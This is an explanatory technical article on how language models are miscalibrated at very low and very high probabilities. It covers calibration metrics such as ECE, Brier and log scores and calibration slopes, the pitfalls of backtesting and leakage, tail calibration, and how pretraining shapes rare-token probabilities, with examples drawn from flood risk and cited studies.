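# Systematic miscalibration of language models at extreme probabilities

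## What calibration means near zero and one

People ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, how likely something is, and the models answer with a number or a phrase such as "very unlikely". A model is well calibrated if these answers match how often the events happen. For example, about 2% of the events to which it gives a 2% probability should happen. Miscalibration is systematic when the errors run in a consistent direction. At extreme probabilities, below about 5% or above about 95%, even an error of very few percentage points can change what a sensible person would do.

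Suppose a homeowner asks two models for the chance that the nearby river will flood the house in the coming year. One answers 2% and the other 0.2%. Both answers mean "unlikely", and they differ by only 1.8 percentage points, but the first describes a 50-year flood and the second a 500-year flood, according to the table in *Floods*, a page of the US Geological Survey (USGS). American flood insurance rules use a threshold that falls between the two. *What Are Flood Maps?*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines the high-risk zones on official flood maps as places with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any given year. In communities that take part in the national insurance program, an owner in such a zone with a government-backed mortgage must buy flood insurance, according to FEMA's *What's Your Flood Risk?*.

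The gap also grows with time. FEMA puts the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage at 26% when the annual chance is 1%. By the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)³⁰, the 30-year chance is 45% when the annual chance is 2% and 6% when it is 0.2%. Claim payments averaged $68,000 between 2016 and 2021. The expected cost of a loss that size is $1,360 a year at 2% and $136 at 0.2%, so a $700 premium is well below the expected loss in the first case and well above it in the second.

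### Calibration

A dry year will not tell the homeowner which model was right, because both answers made a dry year by far the likeliest outcome. Only a large number of answers can settle it. If a model gives 2% to each of 10,000 houses and about 200 of them flood, its 2% is calibrated. If 20 flood, the model overestimated the risk tenfold. Writing Y = 1 for "the event happened", perfect calibration requires

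Pr(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p, for every value of p.

The last clause matters most here, since the condition has to hold at 0.2% as well as at 50%.

Calibration is a property of a population of predictions, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Being calibrated without being informative is even easier when events are rare. If 1% of houses flood each year, a model that gives every house a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions don't distinguish houses on a riverbank from houses on a hilltop. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, similarly found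 that small models were so bad at arithmetic that 0% confidence in every answer would have been reasonably calibrated.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, its network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026).

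Developers train such a network in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers over a very large body of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This produces a base model. Preference tuning then moves the model towards answers that people, or a second model built to predict people's preferences, rate higher. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, a more general method in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a math problem is correct.

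Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later tuning tends to harm their calibration even while it improves their accuracy.

### The probability of a wording, an answer and an event

"The model's probability" can refer to three quantities: the token probability of an answer, the model's confidence that its own answer is right, and its stated probability that some event will happen. Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

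The classic distinctions come from Lin and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Asked for 952 − 55, the model answered 897. They considered three ways to get a probability that 897 is correct:

- The *answer logit* is the probability the network assigns to the text "897" itself, normalized. (A logit is the raw score behind a token's probability.)
- The *indirect logit* comes from adding "True/false:" after the answer and reading off the probability of the token "True".
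- The *verbalized probability* is what the model writes when the prompt asks for its confidence, such as "61%" or "Medium".

All three concern the model's own answer rather than forecasting an event in the world. This distinction is easy to forget when later papers use the same terms.

One weakness of the answer logit is that it measures uncertainty about wording. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, the model may give each phrasing a low probability even when it is sure of the claim. Some of the test questions had many correct answers. For example, "Name any prime number below 208" has 46. A model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each about 2%, an extreme probability, while being certain to answer correctly. In the experiment, the answer logit was far too low on questions of this kind. Its mean squared error was 37.4 (in percent), against 22.0 for verbalized numbers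 from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on addition and subtraction to write its confidence. On multiplication and division, where each question had a single right answer, the answer logit did better, with an error of 10.4 against 15.5 for the verbalized numbers.

Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probabilities of answers from five open models on four question sets. They changed only the text around each answer, keeping fixed the answer itself, the model's stated confidence in it, and whether it was marked correct. The mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The models look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question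 set when measured after the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 when measured in the original prompt. The ranking of the answers changed too, so no simple rescaling would make the two sets of probabilities match.

A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined activity inside a network just after it had written an answer, and found that this activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained.

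An answer of 2% to the flood question estimates the probability of an event, which is separate from the model's confidence in that estimate. The answer is not right or wrong in the way that 897 is, and the model might have good grounds for it or almost none. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, and for a 90% interval around that probability. The median probability was 10%. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their probabilities, but their uncertainty grew at the highest reasoning setting, where the upper end of the interval was 2.7 points higher than at medium. There is no record of past cases to check the 10% against, so its calibration is unknown, however closely the models agree.

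On a yes-or-no question, the two notions can be converted into each other. A model that answers "no" to the flood question with 98% confidence has in effect given the flood a 2% probability. But confidence in the preferred answer normally runs from 50% to 100%, so a chart of that confidence doesn't distinguish a confident "no" from a confident "yes". A model that overestimates rare floods and one that underestimates near-certain ones can therefore produce the same chart.

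The extraction method also matters for events. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compared methods on forecasting questions. The probabilities that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote out had an average calibration error of 0.119, or about 12 percentage points. P(True), a token-based measure similar to the indirect logit, had an error of 0.265.

A fourth quantity, the chance that a model will itself produce some rare output, is a separate subject. Parulekar and Liu (2026) study such chances between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

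### Hedging and overconfidence

If a model gives a 4% probability to an event that happens 1% of the time, it overestimates the event. It also underestimates the complement, giving 96% instead of 99% to the event not happening. These are two descriptions of the same error. Whether models state too much or too little probability therefore depends on which outcome is meant, so it is usually more helpful to ask whether their probabilities are too close to 50% or too far from it.

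Hedging means stating probabilities too close to 50%, which overestimates rare events and underestimates near-certain ones. Overconfidence means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which underestimates rare events, for example by giving a 0.2% probability to something that happens 1% of the time. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) calls these errors under-extremity and over-extremity. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, uses "underconfidence" for prices too close to 50%. This pattern includes the favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much.

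Whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident depends on how well it can tell cases apart. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated how likely it was that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They were overconfident, because almost half of their answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%, yet they were right only about 70% of the time. The image-recognition network that some of them later learned from was underconfident. It was right 94% of the time, but its probabilities were less extreme than that accuracy justified, because training on human judgments had given it a human level of certainty.

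A general lean towards "yes" is another kind of error. For rare events it looks the same as hedging, because both can turn a true 1% into a stated 4%. They differ for near-certain events, where a hedging model turns 99% into 96% and a model with an equally strong lean turns it into about 99.8%. A test made up entirely of rare events therefore cannot distinguish them.

The word "overconfidence" can also mislead. In research on whether a model's answers are correct, it usually means that confidence exceeds accuracy. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) defines it that way, as a score higher than the true probability. For confidences above 50%, this definition agrees with "too extreme". For rare events it does not, because a forecast of 4% for a 1% event would count as overconfident even though it is too close to 50%.

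Language models show signs of both errors. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a model that rarely gave equally extreme probabilities when prediction markets were nearly certain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a general pattern of overconfidence, in which even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 12 points. The first result is based on a comparison with market prices and the second on a comparison with correct answers, so they do not directly contradict each other.

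### Log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of differences between probabilities near zero and one. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Log-odds of the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | +2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | +4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | +6.91 |

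The step from 10% to 1% is about as long on the log-odds scale as the step from 1% to 0.1%, although the first covers 9 percentage points and the second less than one. The two flood answers, 2% and 0.2%, are 2.32 apart, while 50% and 51.8%, which differ by the same number of percentage points, are 0.07 apart. The last column shows that an event and its complement have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign, so an error about one is an error of the same size about the other. The scale has no finite value for certainty, so a model's answer of "0%" cannot be placed on it.

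A straight line in log-odds can also describe a forecaster's errors, and its slope distinguishes hedging from overconfidence. For the novices looking at blood cells, the average line implies that more than 20% of the cells they gave a 1% chance of being cancerous were cancerous.

### Good averages and bad ends

A model can look well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong at the extremes. The simplest reason is that errors near zero and one can cancel in the average. Suppose a model gives 4% to a hundred events, of which one happens, and 96% to another hundred, of which 99 happen. Its average forecast is 50%, and half of the events happen, even though every forecast is too close to 50%.

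Averaging the absolute errors avoids that problem but can still hide large relative errors. If 950 of 1,000 forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the other 50 give 2% to events that happen 0.2% of the time, the average gap between forecast and frequency is 0.09 percentage points. That looks excellent, even though the 50 forecasts are ten times too high.

Errors can cancel even among forecasts with the same stated probability. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built an artificial data set with three groups of cases. The true log-odds were 1 higher than the model's in one group, 1 lower in another, and equal in the third. Sorted by stated probability alone, the forecasts looked nearly calibrated. If the same shifts applied to a stated 1%, with groups of equal size, the true frequencies would be 2.7%, 0.37% and 1%. Their average of about 1.3% is close enough to pass most checks, yet the event would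 be about seven times as likely in the riskiest group as in the safest. On the artificial data, a method that learned which cases belonged together recovered the pattern of errors almost completely, with a correlation of 0.95 between its estimates and the true errors.

Twelve language models tested on four real benchmarks, none specifically about rare events, showed such pockets in many places but not everywhere. Some models had a similar bias across a whole data set. Others were overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, so a correction based only on the stated probability could leave large errors.

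## Measuring errors in very small and very large probabilities

For probabilities near 0 and 1, the result of a calibration test depends heavily on how researchers group and score the forecasts and on which questions they ask.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin it plots the share of events that happened against the average stated probability. Apart from chance, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the size of each bin:

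ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |fₘ − p̄ₘ|

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₘ is the number in bin m, fₘ is the share of those forecasts whose events happened, and p̄ₘ is their average stated probability.

With ten equal-width bins, all probabilities from 0 to 10% fall in the same bin. Suppose a model gives 0.1% to 1,000 events and 5% to another 1,000, for an average of 2.55%. If 20 events in the first group happen and 31 in the second, the frequency is also 2.55%. The bin's point lies exactly on the diagonal and the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though 0.1% was 20 times too low. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) concludes from calibration plots that models seem "decently well-calibrated" for events with less than a 10% chance, which is compatible with errors of this size.

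Narrower bins separate forecasts of 0.1% from forecasts of 5%, but each bin then holds fewer forecasts, so chance affects the result more. If ten events are each forecast at 5%, the share that happen can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is off by at least 5 points. These chance errors don't cancel across bins because ECE uses absolute gaps. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE is statistically biased and depends on the choice of bins. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

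The bins for the lowest and highest probabilities are often nearly empty. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated probability was 62%, but it resolved only 9 conjectures, or about 10%, so it was clearly overconfident overall. But the bin from 90% to 99% held a single conjecture, with a stated probability of 90%. The model failed to resolve it, which would happen one time in ten even if the 90% were right.

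### How many forecasts a test needs

If a model gives 0.1% to 300 events and none of them happens, the result is consistent with the forecasts, but also with a true rate several times higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which only falls to 5% when p reaches about 1%. By the rule of three, if nothing happens in n trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 forecasts without an event can rule out rates above 1% but can't distinguish 0.5% from 0.01%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 forecasts without an event.

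Errors in the other direction are easier to detect. When a model assigns a 1% probability to each of 1,000 independent events, about 10 should happen if the forecasts are right and about 1 if the true rate is 0.1%. These two cases are easy to tell apart, because four or fewer events would occur about 3% of the time in the first and five or more about 0.4% of the time in the second. With only 100 forecasts, a true rate of 0.1% would most likely produce no events, but a true rate of 1% would also produce none 37% of the time.

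Detecting smaller errors takes far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared two forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. The study declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. Even when one of the forecasts was exactly right, the comparison had no winner in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on which forecast was right and on the scoring rule. Few tests of language models cover close to 10,000 independent possible rare events.

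### The Brier and log scores

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, without grouping forecasts into bins. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log score, written as a penalty, is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, in units called nats. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

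These scores also reward a forecaster for telling cases apart, which calibration alone does not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a question for each about whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to the other 95. She is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win and none of the others do. But she has a better average Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and a better average log score (0.032 against 0.056).

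The expected cost of an error is the extra penalty compared with stating the true probability q. For the Brier score it is (p − q)². For the log score it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
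| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

Suppose a model states 1% for an event whose true probability is 0.1%. The Brier score penalizes this error about 1/120 as much as stating 60% for a fair coin toss, while the log score penalizes it about a third as much. The log score also penalizes the opposite error, stating 0.1% for a true 1%, about twice as heavily, whereas the Brier score penalizes both equally.

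The last row shows a more serious problem. When the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0%, which rules the event out, gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 1%. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives a similar example, in which 0% beats 1 in 400 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000, and argues that meteorologists should stop using the score. Serafini and colleagues point out that whenever the true probability is below 50%, a forecast of 0% beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. They think the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, but that the Brier score may still suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

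Under the log score, a single forecast of 0% for an event recorded as happening makes the whole average infinite, even if the record is a clerical error. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% in a data set where an automated search system determined the outcomes. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly in either direction, events with a true chance of 0.1% will be recorded as happening about 1.1% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model would then seem to underestimate their probability by a factor of about 11.

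An average score also depends on the mix of questions. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that even a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is close to 0.25 when the true probabilities are near 50%. For events with a 1% chance it is 0.0099, and a model that always says 0% gets 0.0100. In a mixed set, the questions with probabilities near 50% therefore dominate the average. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but scores 0.25 on the 50% questions, averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events, but scores 0.15 on the 50% questions, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.1.

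A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216, so the models beat that baseline by much less than they beat the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

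### Calibration slope and intercept

The scores measure the size of an error but not its direction. A straight line in log-odds gives the direction:

logit(true) = a · logit(stated) + b

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p. A slope a above 1 means the model hedges, and a slope below 1 means it is overconfident. A negative intercept b means the model leans toward "yes", since the true probabilities are lower than the stated ones across the whole range, and a positive intercept means it leans toward "no". Perfect calibration means a = 1 and b = 0. The table gives the true probabilities that three such lines imply.

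| Stated | Hedging (a = 1.45, b = 0) | Overconfidence (a = 0.7, b = 0) | Lean to "yes" (a = 1, b = −1.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% | 3.9% | 0.24% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 96% | 99% | 90% | 85% |

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the slope for novices judging blood cells was only about 0.28. It rose to 0.55 among those who had practiced with the underconfident network's probabilities. With a slope of 0.55 and an intercept of zero, a stated 1% corresponds to a true probability of 7.5%.

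Medical researchers check risk models with the same line, fitted by logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated log-odds. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* also interprets a slope below 1 as meaning that low risks come out too low and high risks too high. The intercept's meaning depends on how it is fitted. *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model* estimates it with the slope held at 1, so that it measures whether the stated risks are too high or too low overall. If the intercept and slope are fitted together, the intercept estimates the true log-odds at a stated 50%, which may be far from any of the data if all the events are rare. Analysts must also drop answers of 0% and 100%, which have no log-odds, or replace them with something like 0.1% and 99.9%, and the replacement can change the slope. They can also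 use the fitted line to correct later forecasts.

Many question sets mostly resolve "no", because people ask whether something new or dramatic will happen. If a model leans toward "yes" on such a set, nearly all its forecasts are higher than the frequency of the events, and it appears to overestimate rare events in particular. This lean is hard to distinguish from hedging. In the table, the two columns agree at a stated 4% and differ by about 11 events in 10,000 at a stated 1%. The difference becomes large only at 50% and above, where the set has few forecasts.

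The average error also can't distinguish hedging, which moves probabilities toward 50%, from a lean toward high probabilities. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their stated probabilities were on average 7 to 14 percentage points higher than the share of events that happened. Hedging alone can produce such a gap. If 90% of events have a true chance of 5% and the rest have a true chance of 95%, a model that gives them 10% and 90% will be 4 points too high on average. But events to which the models gave about 50% typically happened less than half of the time, which suggests a lean because hedging leaves 50% unchanged.

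Asking a model for the probabilities of both "flood" and "no flood" is a more direct test for a lean toward "yes". Such a lean raises both probabilities, so they add up to more than 100%. If the model is only hedging, they can still add up to 100%.

### Selected questions, leaked answers and correlated events

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test models on questions whose outcomes they already know. This method, called backtesting, can distort the frequency of rare events in the data set. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" In a data set of questions that had resolved by January 2024, this question could only appear with the answer "yes", because it could not resolve to "no" until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that data set had resolved early in this way.

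Questions written from news reports have a similar problem, because news reports cover unlikely events that happened and omit most that didn't. One data set includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this without having read about such a discovery. A probability of 0.01% would be sensible for such questions, but a model that gave it would look wildly overconfident if many of them resolved "yes". Background material can have the same bias. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) measured how far forecasts moved towards the truth as models received more context. The movement was about four times as steep when the context had been prepared with knowledge of the outcome.

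Leakage occurs when a model's training text contains information about the outcomes it is asked to forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes it as a shift towards the outcome from the forecast the model would have made without that information. A shift of half the distance halves the error and, because the Brier score squares the error, cuts the score by 75%. The improvement is largest for outcomes that were surprising and well covered in the training text, which is true of many rare events that happened.

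Leakage pushes a model towards perfect calibration, as Spiro argues, if the model has completely memorized every outcome, but partial leakage can look like hedging. Suppose that without leakage a model would give 2% to each of 1,000 events, of which 20 happen. If leakage moves every forecast halfway to the outcome, the model gives 51% to the 20 events that happen and 1% to the 980 that don't. A reliability diagram would then show an observed frequency of 0% for the 1% forecasts and 100% for the 51% forecasts, even though the forecasts without leakage would have been perfectly calibrated.

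Attempts to remove leakage can also distort the results. Spiro flagged questions as probably leaked if all three models gave more than 95% or less than 5% and were right, then repeated the analysis without those questions, which were 27% of the total. This is a reasonable check on the correlation between models, the study's main subject, but it would invalidate a test of extreme probabilities. If all three models gave 2% to 100 events and two happened, the filter would remove the 98 events that didn't happen and leave only the two that did.

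Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is also not enough to detect leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the cutoff, so none could have seen the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that auditors usually read as leakage, because models know more about the period just after their training. Separating this effect from leakage requires outside information, such as a comparable model that could not have seen the answers.

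Correlated questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 1,000 forecasts concern 50 houses in each of 20 valleys, and a flood hits either a whole valley or none of it, there are only 20 independent observations. A year without floods then puts an upper bound of about 15% on the annual flood rate, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent observations would give. Correlation can also make overconfident models score well. A model that ignores the possibility of a financial crash may give far too little probability to hundreds of related events, but it will score well in every test period without a crash. Adding more models doesn't help much, because their errors are also correlated. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three models.

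### Tail calibration

Many rare events are extreme values of a quantity, such as more than 15 mm of rain in a day. A forecaster can then give a whole probability distribution for the quantity, and Brier scores at ordinary thresholds may reveal little about its upper end. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define what it means for that end to be right. Let Y be the outcome, F(y) the forecast probability that Y is at most y, and t a high threshold. Their basic version has two conditions, which must hold in the limit as t rises towards the largest possible outcome:

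- *Occurrence*: Pr(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1. Outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply.
- *Severity*: Pr(Z ≤ u | Y > t) → u for every u between 0 and 1, where Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). When outcomes do exceed the threshold, they exceed it by the amounts that the forecasts imply.

The occurrence ratio is easy to estimate by dividing the number of events that happen by the sum of the stated probabilities across all forecasts. It also works for ordinary yes-or-no forecasts. If one event happens among 1,000 forecasts of 1%, the ratio is 0.1, which makes the tenfold overestimate obvious, while the ECE is only 0.9 percentage points and looks harmless.

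Z measures how far into the forecast's tail an outcome fell. If Z is 0.9, then of the probability the forecast gave to rain above the threshold, 90% was on amounts smaller than what fell. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecasts underestimate how severe extreme events will be. This can happen even when the occurrence ratio is perfect. A forecaster might predict the right number of very wet days overall without knowing which days are dangerous, and would then usually underestimate the rain on the worst ones.

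Checking tail calibration can reveal errors that the usual tools miss. Allen and colleagues show that forecasts can pass a standard calibration check for whole distributions and still fail in the tail. They also cite a proof that, for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. Combining several scoring rules doesn't solve this, they show. In their case study of 81,548 rainfall forecasts for central Europe, two methods of correcting a weather model looked much more reliable than the original model. The method based on a logistic distribution had an average score about 1% better than the one based on a generalized extreme value distribution. But its tails were too light, so it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain, while the other method was approximately calibrated there.

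No data set reaches the limit in the definition, so in practice evaluators have to choose a threshold. A threshold of 15 mm is roughly the 99.5th percentile of past measurements, so about 400 of the 81,548 cases would normally exceed it. In a set of 1,000 forecasts, about five cases would exceed a threshold at the same percentile.

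## What pretraining does to the probabilities of rare outcomes

Pretraining scores a network with the log score. At each position in a text, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual next token, and the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Because the log score is proper, a network minimizes this loss by matching the true frequencies of next tokens. This works well for common tokens, but for rarer tokens the network has fewer examples to learn from and less incentive to get the probabilities right.

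### Why cross-entropy rewards calibrated token probabilities

Let p be the true distribution of the next token after some context, and q the model's distribution. The average loss is

L(q) = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p‖q)],

where E is the average over contexts. The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. The divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)) is the extra penalty for using q instead of p, and it is zero only when they are equal.

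Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the extra penalty into a part from calibration error and a part from information in the context that the model fails to use. A rule that replaces some probabilities with others can remove calibration error without any new knowledge of language. Suppose a model gives a token 3% in many contexts, and the token follows in 1% of them. Replacing 3% with 1% in these contexts would cut the loss by about 0.009 nats on average. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, so it tends to find such corrections.

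The same relative error adds much less to the expected loss when the token is rare. If the true frequency is 0.01% and the model gives 0.03%, the error is again threefold, but it adds only 0.00009 nats, about a hundredth as much. A network of limited size therefore reduces its loss more by correcting its estimate for a common token than for a rare one, although errors on thousands of rare tokens can add up.

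Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for uncorrected calibration errors in 45 base models from four families. They fitted a calibration slope and intercept to the probability of each model's most likely token on half of the texts, then applied the correction to the other half. The correction reduced the loss by at most 0.044%, and it made one model slightly worse. In the two families for which they report it, the expected calibration error for the most likely token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

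This is good evidence about likely tokens but weak evidence about rare ones. The correction scales the probabilities of all the other tokens up or down together, so it can't detect errors in their relative probabilities. A more flexible correction, which adjusts each token separately, found larger errors in some small models. For one with 70 million parameters, it reduced the loss by 3.6 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, or only about 0.3%, compared with 0.1 thousandths for the simpler correction. But as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a small improvement from one correction doesn't prove that the remaining error is small.

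### From tokens to the meanings of answers

The same answer can be worded in many ways, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated confidence in answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", for example, the model's confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

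Their explanation of why base models might be calibrated in this sense starts from the loss. Suppose a model's answers are right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could then lower its loss by changing the probability of each wording z in the largest group to

p̃(z) ∝ p(z) · e^τ, with τ = −0.44,

and rescaling so that the total is still 1. The group's share falls to 60%, which saves about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no change of this kind, with τ depending only on the confidence, would lower its loss.

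The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, which is plausible but only partly supported by proofs. It also assumes that this particular improvement is easy to learn. To make "Paris" less likely, the model has to start shifting probabilities at the first token, which it can do only if it can already predict how likely its answer is to end up meaning "Paris".

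Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can break this condition. On a hard math problem, the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. At the first token, the model has no good estimate of its final answer, so the correction is no longer easy to learn.

The results of more than 650 tests largely fit the theory. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and the questions covered trivia and math. Base models that answered directly, in a few words or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, including very small ones. On math problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much smaller than that accuracy justified. (Preference tuning often broke the calibration too, usually towards overconfidence.)

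To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This supports the theory, but the evidence is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, on one set of math problems.

The theory covers only the probability of the most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration for every possible answer would require a set of corrections too large for a model to learn. The experiments also provide little evidence about extreme probabilities. With 50 samples, the smallest measurable frequency above zero is 2%, and an answer with a probability of 0.2% would be missing from about 90% of such sets. Near 100%, the calibration measure smooths over about 5 percentage points, which blurs the difference between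 96% and 99%.

### Items that appear only once

Rare items are also hard to learn because there is little data about each. If a phrase occurs once in m tokens of training text, the natural estimate of its frequency is 1/m, but the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about a fortieth of that to more than five times as high. More text would improve the estimate for this phrase, but it would also contain new phrases that occur only once.

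Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a simple model to work out how quickly this problem shrinks. Suppose the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The larger α is, the faster the probabilities fall and the less text consists of rare items. For large m and α above 1, the expected share of the training data made up of items seen exactly once, called singletons, is

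C · m^(1/α − 1),

where C depends only on α. With α = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the share by about 54%. With α = 1.1 it cuts it by only 19%, and as α approaches 1 the benefit almost disappears. Cao and colleagues measured an α of about 1 for words in two collections of ordinary text and 1.5 for computer code.

In their simplified model, producing a singleton makes the rest of the text go wrong, because the training data contains almost no examples of what should follow. To look for this effect in real models, they compared the average penalty on human text with the average entropy of the model's choices as it writes, which should be equal. In base models with up to 72 billion parameters, the entropy was higher than the penalty and the gap grew as the text got longer, which means the models put too much probability on unlikely continuations.

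Larger models did only slightly better on ordinary text. In the newer model families, the gap shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. The singleton formula gives exponents near zero for text and −0.33 for code. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. The match between the measured exponents and the formula is suggestive, but it rests on three data sets, and the older families improved more slowly. The experiment also measured the entropy of whole texts rather than the probabilities of singletons, so it doesn't show that singletons cause the gap.

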